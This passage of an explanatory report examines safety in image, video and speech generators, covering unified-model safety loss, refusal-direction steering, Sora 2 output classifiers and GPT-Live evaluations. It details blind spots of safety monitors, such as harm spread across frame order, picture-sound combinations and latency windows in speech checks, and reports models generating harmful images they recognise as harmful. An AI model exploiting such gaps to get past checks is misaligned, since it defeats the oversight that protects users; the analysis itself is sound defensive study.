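Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Base were both built on the language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base. DeepSeek-VL-Base can interpret images but not generate them, and 64.8% of its written answers were safe. Janus-Pro can do both, and 63.5% of its written answers were safe, so learning to generate images seems to have made almost no difference. The chat version of DeepSeek-VL, which did get safety training, scored 97.8%.

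Peng and colleagues describe the loss as a feature of current training recipes, and say that developers generally don't repeat safety training after turning a language model into a unified one. The choice of recipe also matters, since Show-o2 started from the same Qwen model as Bagel and Tar-7B but gave safe answers 89.4% of the time.

GPT-5 refuses unsafe requests very well in text, so weaker text refusal can't explain the gap between its safety in text and in images. Weaker text refusal does help explain why open unified models are often unsafe in both.

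### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A model may be able to tell that a picture is harmful and draw it anyway. To look for this, Lee and colleagues asked each model to judge its own outputs and compared its verdicts with those of an outside judge. The self-awareness score is the share of cases in which the two agree:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(y_j) = S(y_j)\big]$$

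where $R$ is the outside judge's verdict on output $y_j$ and $S$ is the model's own. Most of the leading models scored around 60% while still producing a lot of harmful content. GPT-5 had the lowest risk ratings, but its self-awareness score was low too. Lee and colleagues conclude that models sometimes recognise harmful requests without managing to block the outputs.

The score is a weak test of that claim. A model whose pictures are harmful 60% of the time would score 60% by calling every picture harmful. It would also score 60% if it flagged only a third of the harmful pictures and none of the harmless ones, even though it would miss most of the harm. It would be better to report the share of a model's own harmful pictures that it flags, alongside the share of harmless ones it flags.

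GPT-5's result suggests that a system's ability to avoid harm can differ from its ability to judge it, if only because outside blocks can make the system safer without improving the model's judgement. Models used as checks provide stronger evidence. GPT-4o caught most of the violating images in JailbreakDiffBench, yet OpenAI still put separate checks around GPT-4o's own image generation.

Training for image generation mostly rewards pictures that look good and match the request, which is separate from whether they break a policy. A model that can recognize a violation may never check for one while it generates an image. With an output check, the model is explicitly prompted to look for violations, which is why it can catch them in images it should have refused to generate.

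### Steering a generator with a language model

Some evidence points the other way and suggests that a language model's sense of what is harmful can help an image generator. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took 1,000 pairs of prompts that differed in one harmful detail. In one pair, a man lies still on a city pavement at night, and in its twin he is a bloodied corpse. They ran the prompts through a language model and averaged the differences between its internal vectors for the safe prompt $x_i^+$ and the unsafe prompt $x_i^-$:

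$$v_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_s(x_i^+) - h_s(x_i^-)\big)$$

This gives a direction that points from harmful to harmless. To translate it for an image generator, they compared how the language model and the generator's text encoder represented 27,000 harmless texts, and fitted a simple mapping between the two. They then added the translated direction $v_t$ to the encoded prompt:

$$\hat h_t(x) = h_t(x) + \alpha v_t$$

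where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged on the I2P prompts, using Llama 3.1 8B as the language model and the mapping that usually cut harm the most. The last column gives FID, a measure of how far the pictures for ordinary captions are from a reference set, where lower is better.

| Generator | Unsteered | Random direction | Language model's direction | FID before and after |
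|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 3.8% | 29.2 → 34.4 |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 3.5% | 34.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 8.7% | 31.5 → 43.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 31.7 → 73.5 |

The effect on Flux1-Schnell is impressive, since a random direction did almost nothing and image quality fell only moderately. The results for Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are harder to attribute to safety. A random direction removed over 40% of the flagged pictures on both, so some of the benefit probably came from garbling the prompt. FID also more than doubled on Z-Image-Turbo, though a gentler mapping raised it only to 42.2 and left 10.5% of that model's pictures flagged.

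It is also doubtful that refusal training is what transferred. The direction captures the difference between two descriptions, and adding it turns the corpse back into a man lying still. Poppi and colleagues derived a similar direction from the generators' own text encoders, and adding it cut Flux1-Schnell's rate to 8.5%. One of those encoders, T5, is an older language model that never had refusal training. The method also changes only the encoded prompt, much like the prompt-editing methods described earlier, so its results are not evidence of whether the image-generating component represents harm at all.

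*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) comes closer to testing refusal itself. The researchers took refusal directions from text and added them to models that were captioning pictures. The models then refused more of the unsafe pictures, without any safety training on pictures. Stronger steering also made models such as Qwen3-VL refuse more of the safe pictures. But these models were writing text, so they could always refuse in words, which a generator that has to produce 576 image tokens could not do.

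Together, the two experiments suggest that the distinction between harmful and harmless carries over from text to images, but that nothing acts on it. Reasoning in words before drawing could help by giving the model a chance to refuse or change its plan. OpenAI's thinking mode reasons this way and produces violating pictures at a lower rate, but its safety training may also explain the difference. Running that mode without the written reasoning would show how much of the improvement came from it.

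## Video and speech

Every frame of a video is an image, so video generators have the same problems as image generators. They also have some of their own, because a video can break a policy even if each frame would be acceptable on its own.

### Harm that no single frame shows

Suppose a short video shows a man helping a woman up from the pavement. Played backwards, it shows him pushing her down. Both versions contain exactly the same frames. A simple check might give each frame $x_i$ a harm score $s(x_i)$ and judge the video by its worst frame:

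$$S(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \max_i s(x_i)$$

The order of the frames doesn't affect this score, so the check can't distinguish the two videos, however good its image classifier is. To tell them apart, it would have to process several frames in sequence or use a description of what happens.

Sound creates a similar problem. A video might show refugees queuing outside a clinic while a cheerful voice says, "Time to take out the rubbish." Separate image and text classifiers would detect only a queue and a household chore. The hatred comes from the combination, so a check has to receive the picture and the words together to detect it. Nonverbal sounds can also change what a scene means, as when screams over a shot of a closed door turn it into a scene of violence.

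### How many frames to check

A ten-second video at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If an image check takes 0.2 seconds of processor time, as in the earlier invented example, checking every frame takes 48 seconds, while checking one frame per second takes 2 seconds.

The saving comes at the expense of short events. If a check samples one frame every $g$ seconds, the chance that it samples an event lasting $d$ seconds is

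$$\min(1,\, d/g)$$

assuming the event could start at any moment. For a flash of nudity lasting a quarter of a second, the figures are:

| Frames checked per second | Processor time | Chance of sampling the flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 25% |
| 2 | 4 s | 50% |
| 4 | 8 s | 100% |
| 24 | 48 s | 100% |

Checking 24 frames per second instead of four takes six times as much computation and does not affect whether this flash gets sampled. It gives the classifier more chances to recognise the flash, but also more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors are independent, it will wrongly block about 1% of harmless videos when it checks ten frames of each, and 21% when it checks all 240. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring frames look nearly identical and the classifier will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

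A provider could also sample unevenly, taking more frames where the picture changes quickly and fewer where it barely moves.

### How OpenAI checked Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2 generated video with matching dialogue and sound effects. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes text and image classifiers that examined the request before generation and could block it. Afterward, OpenAI ran safety models on the video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. These output checks included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a safety reasoning monitor.

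The scene description can help when harm depends on the order of frames. A text classifier can judge the sentence "A man pushes a woman to the ground" even if no single frame would reveal the push. But the check depends on the description, which can leave out the push just as a caption can leave out a hateful armband.

The card doesn't say what produced the descriptions, or whether OpenAI checked every frame or only a sample. It also doesn't say whether the monitor received the frames and transcript together, which it would need to catch the clinic video.

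OpenAI limited what users could do so that its checks wouldn't have to handle some of the hardest cases. At launch it restricted uploads of video and of photorealistic images of people, and didn't support making videos of public figures from text. It blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in through "cameos", a feature that let users control their own likeness. This is a sensible way to handle consent, because nobody can tell from a finished video whether the person in it agreed.

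OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and to videos in Sora's public feed, so a user could receive a video that the feed would not show. OpenAI accepted that classifiers would not be enough for some deceptive videos, because the deception depends too much on context, so it relied partly on watermarks and metadata for those.

OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on April 26, 2026, and set September 24 as the end of developer access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Cost seems to have been a reason, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a broader effort to cut side projects that used a lot of server capacity. The Sora 2 results therefore describe a discontinued product. OpenAI's latest listed system cards don't include one for a video generator, although Images 2.6 can make short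 animations.

### What the Sora 2 scores measure

To test the output checks, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, which had no trained refusals. It then graded the videos and measured how the checks handled them. The false block rates below are 100% minus OpenAI's score for avoiding false blocks.

| Category | Recall | False block rate |
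|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Nudity and sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

Self-harm has the highest recall and the highest false block rate, a combination that a deliberately low threshold would produce. The checks missed 3 in 1,000 violating self-harm videos, compared with 49 in 1,000 for violence and gore.

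The result for extremism and hate is more surprising, since image classifiers usually do badly on hate. Perhaps the transcripts helped, because a video can express hatred in speech. The test videos may also have been unusually blatant. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for frames, descriptions and transcripts, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

A helpful-only generator gives the testers plenty of violating videos. But recall on the released version of Sora 2 could have been lower than these figures if its safety training removed mostly the blatant violations, as seems to have happened with the thinking mode of Images 2.0. On the other hand, OpenAI labels the scores "at output", which suggests that they exclude prompt blocks. If so, the full system would have stopped more violating videos than the table shows.

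None of the categories isolates harm that develops across frames or comes from pairing a picture with a sound. If the test contained few such videos, the checks could have missed nearly all of them and still scored 95% overall.

### Turning speech into text

Transcripts are attractive because they let a provider check speech with the same classifiers and written policies it uses for chat. A speech recogniser converts the audio into words, so even a text-only model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can check a spoken answer. The provider doesn't have to collect labelled recordings of every kind of harm in every accent.

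The transcript leaves out everything except the words. If $A$ turns a recording $a$ into text and $C$ is the text check, the verdict is

$$C(A(a))$$

so any two recordings with the same transcript get the same verdict. "I know where you live" could be a joke between friends or a threat, depending on the tone. "Mum, it's me, I've lost my phone and I need £500" could be a line from a radio play or an imitation of a real daughter's voice. A recording of gunshots and screaming may produce no transcript at all. To catch these, a provider needs checks on the audio itself, such as a classifier for non-verbal sounds or a comparison with the voices of people it wants to protect.

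Recognition errors matter too, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and the difference could make a statement about a drug dose dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests of GPT-Live, the voice model released for ChatGPT in July 2026, for several harms that a transcript would miss. Testers tried child-like voices, impersonation, attempts to identify speakers and altered audio, all with the outside checks switched off. Early testing found that the model already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card reports that later rounds confirmed that OpenAI's fixes were robust, but it gives no figures for any of these results.

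OpenAI later added SynthID watermarks to supported GPT-Live audio, according to a July 31 update to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The watermark would not prevent a person who answers the phone from hearing an imitation of their daughter's voice.

### Checking speech before the sentence ends

A voice service can't check a whole answer before playing it, as an image service can with a picture, because people expect a reply almost at once. Checking is even harder with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks continuously, without waiting for the user to finish a turn.

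Suppose a service checks speech in chunks of $L$ seconds, each check takes $T_c$ seconds, and the service delays all speech by $B$ seconds before playing it. If the model generates speech at speaking pace and the first word of a chunk breaks policy, the user can hear up to

$$\max(0,\; L + T_c - B)$$

seconds of violating speech before the service cuts it off. With two-second chunks, a half-second check and a delay of 0.3 seconds, that is 2.2 seconds, or five or six words at an ordinary speaking rate. To prevent the user from hearing any of it, the service would have to delay every reply by 2.5 seconds, which would make for a very awkward conversation.

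Shorter chunks reduce the exposure, but they also give the check less context. "Mix the bleach with" could end in "cold water", which is ordinary cleaning advice, or in "vinegar", which produces a toxic gas. Stopping the sentence before the last word may interrupt good advice, but by the time the service has checked that word, the user may already have heard bad advice. A model that generates speech faster than it plays could have the full sentence checked before the user hears it, though a model that has to react to interruptions can't usefully generate very far ahead.

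OpenAI checks both sides of a GPT-Live conversation as it unfolds. If there is a possible violation, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text, depending on the risk. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

Milder options should make early checks more practical. Under the earlier threshold formula, the service can act on weaker evidence when a mistake does less harm, and steering an innocent answer about bleach disrupts the user much less than hanging up. The service can therefore steer after half a sentence and wait for stronger evidence before ending the call. OpenAI doesn't publish how often GPT-Live does either by mistake, or how much violating speech users hear before it reacts.

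### Whether text safety carries over to speech

Safety training in text probably carries over better to speech than to images. A voice model can say "I can't help with that" in the same words it learned for written refusals, whereas an image path that always produces a fixed number of image tokens has no room for them. The training could still fail in speech if the model learned to refuse typed requests but doesn't respond the same way when it hears the same words.

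The cleanest test would give one model the same harmful requests in typed and spoken form and have the same judge grade the answers. The GPT-Live card instead compares the new voice models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. OpenAI took one set of prompts from real conversations that users had agreed to share. It made a second set by generating difficult requests from its safety policies and converting them into speech. Higher scores are safer, and a dash means OpenAI reports no score.

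| Category | Old voice mode, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Old voice mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
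| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The old voice mode's scores for illicit behaviour show that answering in words doesn't guarantee safety. It's unclear whether speech was the problem, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and gives no score for a text model on the same ones. A text model might have failed on many of them too.

The choice of test prompts also favours GPT-Live. OpenAI built the real-prompt set around cases that the old models had not handled ideally, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. A new model that was no safer overall, but had different weaknesses, would probably score higher on both. Still, the rise from 0.63 to 0.97 is so large that selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

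On real prompts about emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, down from 0.88. OpenAI says the drop isn't statistically significant. If it used an ordinary comparison of two separate samples, the lack of significance implies fewer than about 270 prompts per model, and a test that small could easily miss a real decline of a few points.

OpenAI takes strong results on the synthetic set as a sign that safety training is "transferring for clear, intentionally constructed risks", but warns that these results may not carry over to real use. The results are weak evidence of transfer from text to speech specifically. OpenAI trained GPT-Live itself to respond safely, so its scores could reflect training on spoken conversations. The tests also allowed GPT-Live to delegate complex work to OpenAI's other models. When it did, a model with its own safety training may have done the difficult part, leaving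 GPT-Live to speak the result.

It is also unclear how much the tests depended on sound. OpenAI says it transcribed the audio of the real prompts before generating the model's response. If the model received only the transcript, the test left out the user's tone, which might matter a lot when someone is distressed. The model did receive the synthetic prompts as audio, but speech made from a written script may not sound much like a distressed person.

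A newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, has powered voice conversations for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers since October 15, 2026, and has its own system card. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型*, 2026). It recognises letters and numbers more reliably, and developers can choose which model handles the work it delegates. If a developer chooses one with weak safety training, the voice model may read out an unsafe answer even if its own safety training is strong.
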